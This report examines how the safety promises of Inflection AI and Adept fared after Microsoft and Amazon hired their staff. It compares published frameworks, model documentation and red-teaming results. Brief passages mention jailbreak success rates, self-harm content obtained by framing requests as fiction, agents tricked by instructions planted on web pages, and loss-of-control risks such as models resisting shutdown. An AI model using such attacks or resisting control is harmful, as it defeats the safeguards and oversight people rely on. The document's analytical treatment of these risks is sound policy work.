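The public bounty and the psychological research were both due while Suleyman was in charge. The technical safety paper had no deadline, but Inflection AI called it "forthcoming" in July 2023, eight months before the deal. The paper was meant to follow a June 2023 memo on how well the company's first model performed.

The missing documentation for Inflection-2.5 is the clearest failure from this period, because the old team released the model twelve days before Microsoft announced the deal. Inflection AI evidently had people who could document a model carefully. It gave detailed results for mathematics, coding and physics, and its staff had found mistakes in nearly a quarter of the reasoning, maths and coding questions in a popular test and published a corrected version. On safety, the company wrote that the model maintained Pi's "extraordinary safety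 standards" but offered no test results.

This omission probably did not breach the White House commitments. They covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and by Inflection's own figures the new model reached just over 94% of GPT-4's average performance. The October policy had no such threshold. Inflection had written that it was "implementing a process" to supply "applicable safety documentation" with every new model. The word "applicable" leaves some room for choice, but it is hard to read it as allowing the company to publish nothing.

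It isn't clear whether the approaching deal caused these failures. The CMA cites papers about the deal for Microsoft's board dated 12 March 2024, five days after the launch, but it redacted the dates of the negotiations, so talks may or may not have been distracting Inflection's leaders when they released the model. A party the CMA did not name also told it that Inflection was having difficulty bringing Pi up to the standard it needed to compete with leading models. That difficulty may have led to both the missed promises and the deal, since a struggling company might neglect a research paper and also look for a way out.

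The deal may still have made the delays permanent. If the team had stayed, a paper expected in the winter might have appeared in the spring. After March 2024, most of the people who knew what it would contain worked for Microsoft, and Inflection's new managers had no obvious reason to finish it.

### Promises that fell due under the new management

Inflection 3.0 was the remaining company's first chance to keep the promise about documentation. In his launch post, White discussed performance, price and keeping customers' data secure, but not how Inflection had tested the model for dangerous or harmful behaviour. Customers may have received such information privately, but the promise had been part of a policy on public disclosure, meant to help outsiders judge a model's risks and decide what it was suitable for.

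The business customers had good reason to want that information. White told Tech Brew that hundreds of people were paying to use the model through Inflection's developer service, and that some were considering it for "wellness". Someone building a wellness product would need to know how the model responds to a user in crisis and whether it came with Pi's safeguards.

Selling software that customers run themselves also limits what Inflection can monitor. In 2023 its safety team could watch for suspicious behaviour because every conversation with Pi passed through its systems. One of White's customers, a wealth management firm, needed to run the model where no data could leave its network. Inflection normally couldn't see misuse there, so the customer has to watch for it. Inflection could build some protection into the software, and Mittal lists "enterprise specific safety models" among the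 new team's achievements, but he doesn't explain what they do or how well they work.

The deal is a plausible cause of these later failures, since the new managers had to rebuild nearly the whole company. But by early 2025 they could do difficult work. Their engineers had spent several weeks rewriting hundreds of low-level programs so the model would run on Intel's chips, and the company had also bought two others and resumed training. A short account of how they had tested Inflection 3.0 would have taken much less effort, which makes it more likely that they gave it a low priority.

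Inflection has since claimed both a fresh start and the old team's record. In a February 2025 job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research Engineer (LLM Safety)*, the company said it had been "re-founded in March of 2024". But when it launched Inflection AI Labs in 2026, White said that "we pioneered personal intelligence" three years earlier, which was the work of Suleyman's team. Like the Seoul signature, claiming that work makes it harder for Inflection to disown the earlier promises.

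### Safety work at Inflection now

Four public documents that describe Inflection's current rules are dated 22 December 2025: a protocol for users at risk of suicide, a content moderation policy, a notice about model training and the terms of service. The shared date suggests a single round of legal compliance. None of the documents mentions the October 2023 policy.

The most specific of Inflection AI's safety commitments is its suicide protocol. *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* cites the section of California's business code on companion chatbots. If Pi detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it is supposed to acknowledge the user's distress at once and direct them to a local crisis service. It may also pause the conversation so that the user takes a break. Inflection says it runs its own safety tests on its models and that Pi tells new users they are talking to an AI.

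The protocol covers part of what the old team was trying to do when it brought in mental health professionals to test difficult conversations. It is more likely to last because the law requires it, so Inflection can't quietly drop it. But it covers only suicide and self-harm, not emotional dependence or manipulation by the model, which was Matthew Gray's worry about the 2023 policy.

For other kinds of harm, Inflection relies on automated filters and user reports. Its *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* lists risks including violent extremism, misinformation and child safety. When a user reports something, Pi's support team may review it and can suspend the account responsible. The company also mentions a safety team that "continuously monitors and refines" its policies and tools. This differs from the work Inflection described in 2023, when it said safety specialists were on call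 at all hours to respond to alerts. They may still be, but the current policy does not include that commitment.

According to its training notice, Inflection still trains models and evaluates "potential risks and ethical considerations" before it starts developing a new language model. An outside firm flags inappropriate or sensitive web addresses so that Inflection can exclude them from the data. Most of the notice concerns privacy, and it does not include the earlier assurance that the chief executive and the lawyers would review every dataset.

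The best evidence that Pi is safe in at least one respect comes from outside the company. Researchers at Northeastern University tested leading AI systems with questions about suicide and self-harm. In *AI Safety*, White quotes their finding that Pi was the only model tested that gave only contacts and resources for getting help in both test cases. He credits several design choices. For example, Pi takes earlier messages into account, so if a user talks about depression and later asks about the nearest high bridges, it is supposed to connect the two. It also applies different safeguards when a conversation becomes sensitive.

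Two test cases can't show that Pi is generally safe, and White naturally publicised a good result. The result is still a better guide to Pi's behaviour than any of the company's policies, because someone else did the testing. It also shows that a company can fail to publish what it promised and still have a product that handles a dangerous situation well. The team that left may deserve some of the credit, since it had worked on just this kind of conversation.

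Inflection's job adverts give an impression of who does this work. The February 2025 advert, for a research engineer specialising in language model safety, appeared in the month the company's Seoul framework was due. On 6 February 2026, the company advertised for a *Product Lead, Safety Systems & Trust* (2026). Another copy of the advert listed duties including leading red-teaming and building automated stress tests. The new hire would also work across the company to "define Inflection AI's trust and safety ecosystem". The company advertised a nearly identical post on 19 April.

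The job involved defining the system and establishing its standards, which suggests that much of it did not yet exist almost two years after the original staff left, although a company may also recruit for a job like this to expand a team that already works well. It was also a product job. In 2023 Inflection had promised a safety team that answered to no product team. It is unclear from the advert who the new lead would report to, but the role combines developing products with setting the standards they must meet.

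It is unclear whether the October 2023 policy is still on Inflection's website. The AGORA database has preserved the text, and there is no sign that Inflection formally withdrew it. The company's July 2023 post about the White House commitments is still online with a 2026 copyright notice. Websites often update such notices automatically, so the date doesn't show that anyone at Inflection has recently reaffirmed the commitments.

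### Did Inflection still owe a Seoul framework?

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI testing nonprofit METR, included Inflection among the signatories without a framework in March 2025 and still did in December.

The best defence of the omission is that a company without frontier models has no use for a frontier safety framework. When Inflection-2.5 came out, it did not quite match GPT-4, and OpenAI had released a better model by the time of the Seoul summit. Three months before the deadline, White said publicly that he was leaving the race to build frontier models. The public would also have gained little from Inflection's views on when to halt a model less capable than those already on sale, because the severe dangers a framework addresses usually appear first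 in the most capable models.

There is no sign that Inflection offered this defence at the time, which makes it less convincing. If Inflection-2.5 was too weak to count as a frontier model, it was already too weak on the day Inflection signed, which would mean the company joined a list of frontier developers with nothing for its promise to cover. The deal can't excuse the missed deadline either, because the "re-founded" company made this promise itself.

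White's description of Inflection also weakens the defence that a framework for frontier models doesn't apply to the company. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the chief executive told Tech Brew that he had joined partly because Inflection was among seven leaders in building frontier models. He may have been thinking of the original seven White House signatories, but he still described the company as a frontier developer, and it is training larger models than before.

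Inflection broke its promise to publish a framework by February 2025. The rest of its Seoul commitments have probably lapsed, because nothing the company has announced since suggests that it makes models that rival the industry's best.

The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from the most capable models, and a company could meet them without considering whether a lonely person relies too heavily on a chatbot. The fact that Inflection offers a companion chatbot to the public is a good reason to expect safety work from the company, but it does little to show that Inflection still owed a framework under those commitments.

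The companion chatbot, Pi, matters much more for the October 2023 policy. Inflection's promises to monitor Pi, study its psychological effects and publish its limitations did not depend on how its models compared with anyone else's. Pi also now has more information about its users than it did then. Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy*, updated in August 2026, says the company may use what people tell Pi to infer their emotional state and to train its models, though users can opt out of the training and of having their voices analysed for emotion. Inflection AI's *Terms of Service* restrict Pi to adults and, with some exceptions, limit the company's liability to $100.

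Inflection AI Labs would be an obvious place to do the psychological research that Inflection promised for early 2024. Inflection AI says the programme will publish research and technical papers. Its first report covers how many AI tools people use and what they want from them, such as coaching or recipe suggestions. The announcement of Pi Journeys includes no safety test results, although the product is for people going through some of the most difficult periods of their lives.

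## The former Inflection team inside Microsoft

When Inflection's staff joined Microsoft, Microsoft's safety promises replaced the ones they had made at Inflection. Microsoft specifies more precisely which dangers would stop a release, but it leaves the decision to executives, whereas Inflection had promised an independent safety team with a veto. Microsoft's rules for severe risks probably don't apply to MAI-Thinking-1, the main reasoning model from Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI. Even so, the division published far more about that model's safety than Inflection had about Inflection-2.5 or 3.0.

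### The rules in force when the team arrived

Microsoft had signed the White House commitments before the team arrived and signed the Seoul commitments two months after, but it did not yet have its own safety framework. In October 2023 it had told the British government that it relied on a joint board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed which capabilities would trigger a review before a model's first release, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. That arrangement suited a firm that got its best models from OpenAI, but not a new division that would build its own models.

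At first, a commercial contract limited the division's models more firmly than any safety promise did. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all tasks, and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Unlike the White House commitments, the cap was a specific number that OpenAI had an obvious interest in enforcing. A new agreement in October 2025 gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (The News International, *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*).

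### How Microsoft's framework works

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) appeared in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. It covered three dangers, which were help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and models that can do expert work, including AI research, on their own. A year later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

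As an early warning, Microsoft first benchmarks a model's general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, testers examine it more closely and try to bring out everything it can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add protections and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. It promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

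| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful help to an expert with a new weapon, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one | Help to an expert with a highly dangerous new weapon, or much lower barriers for an unskilled person to a known one |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help to a low- or medium-skilled attacker in causing severe disruption | Help to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or to experts in attacking hardened targets |
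| Autonomy | Several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet set | Not yet set |

Microsoft has named loss of control and manipulation as severe risks. The Seoul commitments require thresholds, but Microsoft has not set the point at which it would stop for either risk because it is still researching how to test for them and how much of each to accept.

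The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. They receive a recommendation, which must include arguments that the risks are low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. Microsoft does not name these officers in the framework, so an outsider can't tell whether the head of the division that built a model might help approve it. The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

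The 2026 revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Microsoft now promises to publish material changes within 30 days, instead of only "where appropriate". It also added a round of benchmarks after post-training. But it now has to discuss improvements to the framework only once a year instead of twice. It used to repeat the closer examination of a model at least every six months, and now does so only if the model's risks change materially.

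### Whether the framework covers the division's models

The framework covers Microsoft AI in principle, because it governs "first party frontier model development at Microsoft" and contains no exemption for the division. But it applies only to certain models. The 2025 version covered any model that a Microsoft team was optimising for frontier capabilities or whose initial training took more than 10^26 calculations. In 2026 Microsoft replaced both tests, and the framework now covers models that face frontier requirements under laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law or New York's RAISE Act. It also covers models that Microsoft has fine-tuned very heavily.

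MAI-Thinking-1, which the division announced in June 2026, probably falls below the legal thresholds for training computation. According to its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model uses 34.7 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Multiplying these two numbers by six, a common rule of thumb, gives a rough estimate of 7 × 10^24 calculations. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and California's threshold is 10^26. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learned to reason, which could bring the total closer to the EU threshold.

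If this is right, Microsoft has kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but the framework does not require it to rate its own division's main reasoning model. The model would still go through the company's general AI governance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that verifies that teams have dealt with risks, but the promise to publish a risk rating is in the framework.

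The technical report's sections on safety tests and red-teaming contain no such rating. A rating would have been useful because Microsoft treats advanced software engineering ability as one early warning of danger, and Microsoft AI claims in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that its model is "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark.

### Inflection's policy and Microsoft's compared

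Inflection's October 2023 policy covered more models and more everyday safety work, while Microsoft's framework is more precise about the worst cases.

| | Inflection, October 2023 | Microsoft, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a launch | An independent safety team | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Reason to stop | A failed evaluation, with no stated level of risk | A risk still high or critical after safeguards |
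| Safety documentation | With every new model | For models in scope, including test results and a risk rating |
| Monitoring | Safety staff on call around the clock | Monitoring "as appropriate", with no stated hours |
| Outside testing | Expert red-teaming and a public bug bounty | Qualified third parties, depending on the model's risk |
| Psychological effects on users | Research due in early 2024 | Harmful manipulation at scale, with no threshold yet |

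On paper, Inflection gave safety staff more power than Microsoft does. Microsoft's executives must weigh a model's benefits and presumably also care about its commercial success. Microsoft's framework gives experts outside the development team a smaller role, deciding whether to bring in external evaluators.

Microsoft's arrangement is more likely than Inflection's to survive a mass departure. It assigns the decision to whoever holds particular positions, and a company of Microsoft's size will refill those positions if people leave. Inflection's veto depended on its staff, and the deal removed nearly all of them. There is no public example of Inflection's safety team stopping a launch, so the veto may have been weaker in practice than it sounded.

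Inflection promised documentation for every model, with few details about what it would contain. Microsoft specifies the contents but requires documentation for far fewer models, so a former Inflection employee working on a medium-sized model there has a weaker published duty to document its safety than they did at Inflection.

The two companies' promises overlap in one place, the G7's Hiroshima code. Inflection supported the code in October 2023, and Microsoft now reports on its own practices under the same process. Microsoft's submission, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, cites the Frontier Governance Framework as defining the risks that need extra governance. The code's action on finding problems after release therefore remained relevant to the team's work through Microsoft's participation rather than Inflection's.

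### Safety documents for the division's models

Microsoft AI began public testing of MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model it had trained in-house, on 28 August 2025. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model* reports that the test took place on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The model ranked about 13th, and Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models* listed safety among the subjects on which the launch was attracting scrutiny. LMArena rankings reflect which answers people prefer, so they can't show whether a model is safe.

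The division publishes model cards for its image generators, short documents on what a model is for and where it may fail. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2 Model Card* warns that such models can produce harmful or unexpected pictures, and describes filters on the training data and the finished product. The later *MAI Image 2.5 Pro Model Card* rules out uses such as impersonating real people. The cards for MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.6 also list out-of-scope uses.

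Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains little detail. Its entry for an acceptable use policy reads "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. For safety, the card refers readers to the technical report, which is much more informative.

Microsoft AI tested whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it refused harmless ones. It judged that the model balanced the two better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories, with the largest gains on CBRN weapons, self-harm, and elections and politics. It also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Simple tricks worked 4.4% of the time. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft AI ran these comparisons itself, and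 the rival models' results include their providers' own safety filters.

Red-teamers inside the division ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each a conversation of five to ten turns. Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside vendors did further tests. One recurring weakness was that people could obtain self-harm content by presenting the request as fiction. The division used the findings to retrain the model, which cut the success rate of mental health attacks by about 20% and of jailbreaks by about 44%. How often the attacks still worked can't be calculated from these percentages alone.

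Microsoft AI's own red-teamers worked mainly in English and did not test the model while it used tools, although the division promotes it for coding tasks that require them. The company also wrote that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". Such tests measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, rather than whether it refuses. If adaptive attacks get past the safeguards more than a quarter of the time, it matters how much help the model could then give.

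In its 2023 policy, Inflection promised wider expert red-teaming for CBRN risks and did not limit it to frontier models, so the policy might have required more testing here than Microsoft's framework did. But the Inflection team released its last model, Inflection-2.5, without publishing any safety results. Microsoft AI, under the same chief executive and chief scientist, has published methods, numbers and some unflattering findings. Microsoft's resources probably explain much of the improvement.

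The division has handled one specialised model more cautiously. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* restricts the model to one Microsoft security system, codenamed MDASH, because its skills could help attackers as well as defenders. Microsoft's framework recommends releasing novel or advanced models to trusted users first, and the restriction follows the same idea, whether or not the framework formally applied.

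### Where the people are now

Suleyman is still chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (November 2026), but his job has narrowed. In March 2026 Microsoft put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who reports to Nadella, in charge of the consumer and business versions of Copilot. Suleyman now focuses on building models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman 'freed up' for superintelligence push*.

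In November 2025, chief scientist Simonyan and other senior researchers joined a new team, led by Suleyman, to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025)).

It is much harder to trace the staff who did Inflection's safety work. The CMA redacted the list of jobs held by the people Microsoft hired. Microsoft AI mentions safety researchers among its red-teamers in its account of the testing but does not name them, so neither document shows whether any of them came from Inflection. The attention to self-harm and mental health resembles the old team's work on Pi, but other companies test for self-harm too, so this is weak evidence that particular people brought the practice with them.

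### Suleyman on AI companions

Suleyman brought the idea of a companion chatbot to Microsoft. In April 2025, according to TelecomTalk, he presented Copilot as a companion that remembers "not just what you said, but who you are" and is there for people who want to unburden themselves after a hard day. Inflection had marketed Pi in much the same way.

His concern about the effects of such products also seems to have moved with him. He has argued against AI that imitates consciousness by simulating emotions, desires and a sense of self. In September 2026 his division published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, 37 pages of rules for its models' behaviour. The models should discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One planned test checks whether a model makes clear that it is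 artificial when a user seeks an emotional bond. Microsoft also concedes that nobody has settled how to measure an AI's effect on human wellbeing, a question close to the one Inflection had promised to research by early 2024.

The code may not cover the conversations where this matters most. It applies only to Microsoft's in-house models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, while Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft could impose similar rules on Copilot by other means, but Suleyman, the person most associated with them, would not be in charge of doing so because he no longer runs the product directly.

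Microsoft was not yet training any models on the code when it published the draft, and planned to revise it by the end of 2026 after a six-week consultation (ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The company asked the public where the wording was "too loose to evaluate". The same question could fairly be asked about much of Inflection's policy.

Suleyman's influence can also be overrated. Inflection wrote its suicide protocol for Pi long after he left, so companies can develop rules for vulnerable users without a particular founder.

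### Suleyman on limits to superintelligence

In 2023 outside critics complained that Inflection had not engaged with the possibility of an AI system escaping control. Suleyman now talks about that danger often. When he announced the superintelligence team in November 2025, he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Inflection had published very little on the subject, so he did not simply bring its published position to Microsoft.

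In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked what kind of AI the world really wants. Someone who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, expected accusations of "safety washing", meaning the use of safety talk as publicity, but thought the essay was an honest attempt to think about the future. Another objection in the discussion was that Suleyman's insistence on humans mattering more than AI could lead him to dismiss every ethical concern about how people treat digital minds.

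A month later he came closer to a promise, saying in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". This position was less novel in the industry than he thought, since Microsoft and the other Seoul signatories had already promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Microsoft's own framework had contained a promise to pause since February 2025.

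Microsoft also has no threshold for the danger the pledge addresses. It added loss of control to its framework two months after the interview, but its change log links the revision to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York, so regulation is a better-supported explanation than Suleyman's influence. Until Microsoft sets a threshold, outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether a system has "the potential to run away", and Suleyman or the executives who approve releases could always conclude that it doesn't.

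The draft code is more specific about how models should behave. They must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning, and they should fail a task if completing it would break a rule (Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*). These are useful design aims, but they don't restore the safety team's veto. A company can train a model to accept human control and still release it before knowing whether the training worked.

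Business pressure works against Microsoft's safety commitments. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that his personal mission was to build superintelligence at Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* suggests that the company also wants to depend less on outside suppliers, who could control a critical part of its software. In November 2026 Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith pointed out that Microsoft was racing to the frontier at the time and bringing AI agents to Windows 11. The framework treats the full automation of AI research as a critical risk, but it doesn't forbid Microsoft to pursue it. The company may still release a model with this capability if it decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk to medium.

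## Adept and Amazon

Adept had promised the public very little about safety when Amazon hired its founders in June 2024, so there was little for the deal to transfer. The move may have brought the team under more formal commitments, since Amazon had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments and Adept had signed neither. The deal's clearest drawback was that it took away people who could have resumed updating two models that Adept had released for anyone to download. Adept had stopped updating them months before the deal.

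### What Adept built

David Luan, who had run research and engineering at OpenAI, co-founded Adept in 2022 to build AI agents, models that operate software for a user instead of only answering questions. *ACT-1* (2022) describes the company's first agent, which worked through a Chrome browser extension. The model received a simplified version of the web page, chose something to click or type, and used the result to choose its next action. A user could type one sentence to have the model carry out a task in the sales software Salesforce that might otherwise take ten or more clicks.

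An agent can do some kinds of harm more directly than a chatbot, because it acts inside the user's accounts. Clark (2022), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that an AI taking many steps on a computer was exactly the kind that safety researchers worry about. Adept's agents could also handle sensitive information. According to Adept's *Privacy Policy* of March 2024, its browser extension could record what users did in their browser windows, including access tokens and other credentials if they connected the agent to other services.

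### What Adept promised

In its ACT-1 announcement, Adept acknowledged that its systems could cause harm through misuse or by being "misaligned with user preferences". It said it would use large amounts of human feedback to evaluate how well its models satisfied those preferences. To counter misuse, it planned to use machine learning techniques and "careful, staged deployment". It gave no dates or tests, and no level of risk at which it would stop.

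The first of these plans is close to ordinary product development, since any company wants to know whether customers like its products. It also does not protect against a user with bad intentions, because an agent that helps someone commit fraud may satisfy that person's preferences perfectly.

Staged deployment is easier to check, and Adept did some of it. In November 2023, more than a year after announcing ACT-1, the company opened Adept Experiments, a programme that people had to apply to join. But in the two months before, Adept had published the weights of two other models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B. A developer can't expand access to open weights gradually or withdraw them if something goes wrong.

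Persimmon-8B was a language model and not an agent, so the plan for staged deployment arguably didn't cover it. That defence is weaker for Fuyu-8B, which could interpret images as well as text. In its *Blog*, Adept called Fuyu-8B a small version of the model behind its product and suggested computer control as a research use. Adept may reasonably have thought that a model this small was too weak to do much damage.

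None of the eight announcements on Adept's blog between April 2022 and May 2024 is a general safety policy like the one Inflection wrote in October 2023. The last announcement said Adept had passed a SOC 2 Type 1 audit, in which an outside auditor examines the design of a company's controls for protecting data at a particular date. That date was 28 March 2024, three months before most of the staff left, so the audit can't show whether the controls still worked afterwards.

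Adept also had terms of use, which the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Foundational Models* lists alongside other AI developers' policies, but such terms mainly restrict what users may do. Adept's public safety promises amount to a few sentences from 2022, though the company may have made others through an industry group or in contracts with customers.

Adept warned users in its privacy policy that it might have to disclose their information in a merger or other corporate transaction. Adept made no similar provision for its plans on misuse and staged deployment.

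### The terms of the deal

Adept announced the departures on 28 June 2024. It had raised over $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Adept said that continuing to build both general AI models and a product for businesses would have required a lot of time raising money.

Luan went to Amazon with four other co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Two more, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, had already left to start another company. The move was much larger than the first reports suggested when they mentioned only "a few other employees". GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well funded enterprise AI startup Adept* put Adept's staff at around 100, based on LinkedIn, and Amazon said that about 20 would remain. Amazon hired two-thirds of the staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article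 in a newsletter that disclosed a link to Amazon through Andrew Ng, who sits on Amazon's board. If these figures are right, about a dozen people left Adept without joining Amazon.

Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, multimodal models (which handle images and text) and a few datasets. The companies did not disclose the price. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024) reported that Zach Brock, previously Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive and that Tim Weingarten stayed as head of product. The remaining company planned to sell agents based on its existing models.

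Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's AGI team, explained the deal to his staff in a memo that Amazon gave to GeekWire. He expected the licence to "accelerate our roadmap" for agents that automate office work. He put Luan in charge of a team called AGI Autonomy and of an existing Amazon group working on automation. He did not mention safety or Adept's earlier plans for staged deployment. The companies may still have discussed safety, since a welcome memo would not necessarily include everything in their contract.

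### The models Adept left online

Adept published Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both are still useful for studying the deal because their pages keep a dated history of changes.

*Releasing Persimmon-8B* (Elsen, Odena et al., 2023) says that Adept trained the model from scratch and matched the performance of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 with 37% as much training data. It also says that Adept did nothing to control toxic outputs because this was a "raw model release". An early version of Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* gives a similar warning and tells users to expect to fine-tune the model themselves. These warnings were honest, but Adept left safety to whoever downloaded the models.

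| | Persimmon-8B | Fuyu-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Creative Commons, non-commercial only |
| Adept's own safeguards | None in the base model | None |
| Last update shown on Adept's profile | 11 October 2023 | 4 November 2023 |

Updates to Adept's pages had therefore stopped about eight months before Amazon's deal. Hugging Face's staff made even the last edits to Fuyu-8B's documentation, according to the history in Adept's *fuyu-8b* (2023). Adept had probably turned to its product and a larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, which it announced in January 2024.

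Adept had responded quickly to proposed changes when its models were new. On 19 October 2023 a Hugging Face employee proposed a correction to Fuyu-8B's licence label, and one of the model's creators accepted it the same day (osanseviero (2023), in *Fix license*). Hugging Face's staff later suggested at least two changes to the settings of Persimmon-8B's chat version, one of them apparently before the deal, but neither change was in the main files of Adept's *persimmon-8b-chat* in April 2026.

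One neglected request was for a safer file format. Adept had published Persimmon-8B's weights in pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Users asked for a format that stores only data, and an automated tool offered a converted copy. Both requests were still open in March 2025 on the discussion page of Adept's *persimmon-8b-base*. Nothing suggests that Adept's own files contain anything malicious, but someone could circulate an altered copy, and users accustomed to pickle would have less reason to be suspicious.

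Users also have no obvious contact for reporting faults. The short description of the chat model has no limitations section and no contact, only a link to Adept's blog. The early Fuyu-8B card has no contact for faults either. Users can post on the discussion pages, where the requests about file formats went unanswered, or write to the general address in Adept's privacy policy. The chip company NVIDIA used to run Fuyu-8B for outside developers but has retired the service. NVIDIA's *fuyu-8b* stated that the company neither owned nor developed the model and referred users back to Adept's card.

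Even the licence is now uncertain. Hugging Face and the European Open Source AI Index's *Persimmon* both list the chat version under the Apache licence, but SourcePulse's *adept-inference*, apparently an automated summary of the accompanying code, gives a licence that forbids commercial use. The summary could be wrong. If Adept did publish conflicting terms, a business would need someone at Adept to resolve them before it could safely use the model.

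This neglect began before the deal, but the deal made it less likely to end. Elsen, Odena and Nye, who had all worked on Persimmon-8B, went to Amazon. The last person to update the chat version used the name "ekelsen", which suggests it was Elsen. Amazon's licence let it use Adept's technology, but the published terms didn't make Amazon responsible for copies that other people had downloaded.

People were still using the models long after the updates stopped. Around early 2025, Adept's Hugging Face profile showed about 13,500 recent downloads for Fuyu-8B and more than 4,000 for the chat version of Persimmon-8B, while Fuyu-8B's public demo displayed an error. Neither model is likely to be very dangerous, since much more capable ones are freely available, but the same neglect would matter more for a stronger model. A developer can't recall open weights, so the main protection it can still offer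 is warnings and corrected versions, which require someone to keep working on the model.

Signing the White House commitments would not have solved this problem, since they contain no promise to maintain old models.

### The team's work at Amazon

Luan's team became the basis of Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco, which the company formally established in December 2024. The lab's first major release, in March 2025, was Nova Act, a model and a set of tools for building agents that work in web browsers. Amazon made it generally available that December. Customers included the car rental firm Hertz and the password manager 1Password, according to Luan's account in GeekWire. Nova Act was close to what Adept had set out to build with ACT-1, but it had access to Amazon's customers and computing power.

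At Seoul, Amazon had promised to publish a safety framework for its frontier models, and it has since produced its Frontier Model Safety Framework. Whether Nova Act counts as a frontier model is debatable. The Seoul definition includes systems as well as models, so an agent can qualify, but only if it is general-purpose and as capable as the best. Luan said that Nova Act had reached the top of REALBench, a ranking of agents, which supports including it. But a system can be the best at operating a browser and still be worse than its rivals at biology or mathematics.

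If Amazon applies the Seoul definition narrowly, it could assess its general Nova models under the framework and treat Nova Act as a product built with similar technology. That would miss part of the risk, because testing whether a model answers dangerous questions shows little about what an agent will do with access to someone's accounts, for example if a web page contains instructions meant to trick it.

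The White House commitments are no clearer on this point, because a specialised agent may not count as more powerful than the industry's best models, even if it does its job very well. Amazon's general promises on safety teams and research still apply, but they don't require any particular test of Nova Act.

### Whether the deal increased coverage

The move made the team subject to safety commitments, at least on paper, because Amazon had signed at Seoul five weeks before the deal. No promise to a government would have covered an equally powerful agent built at Adept. Inflection's staff could not gain commitments this way because they moved between two companies that had made the same White House commitments.

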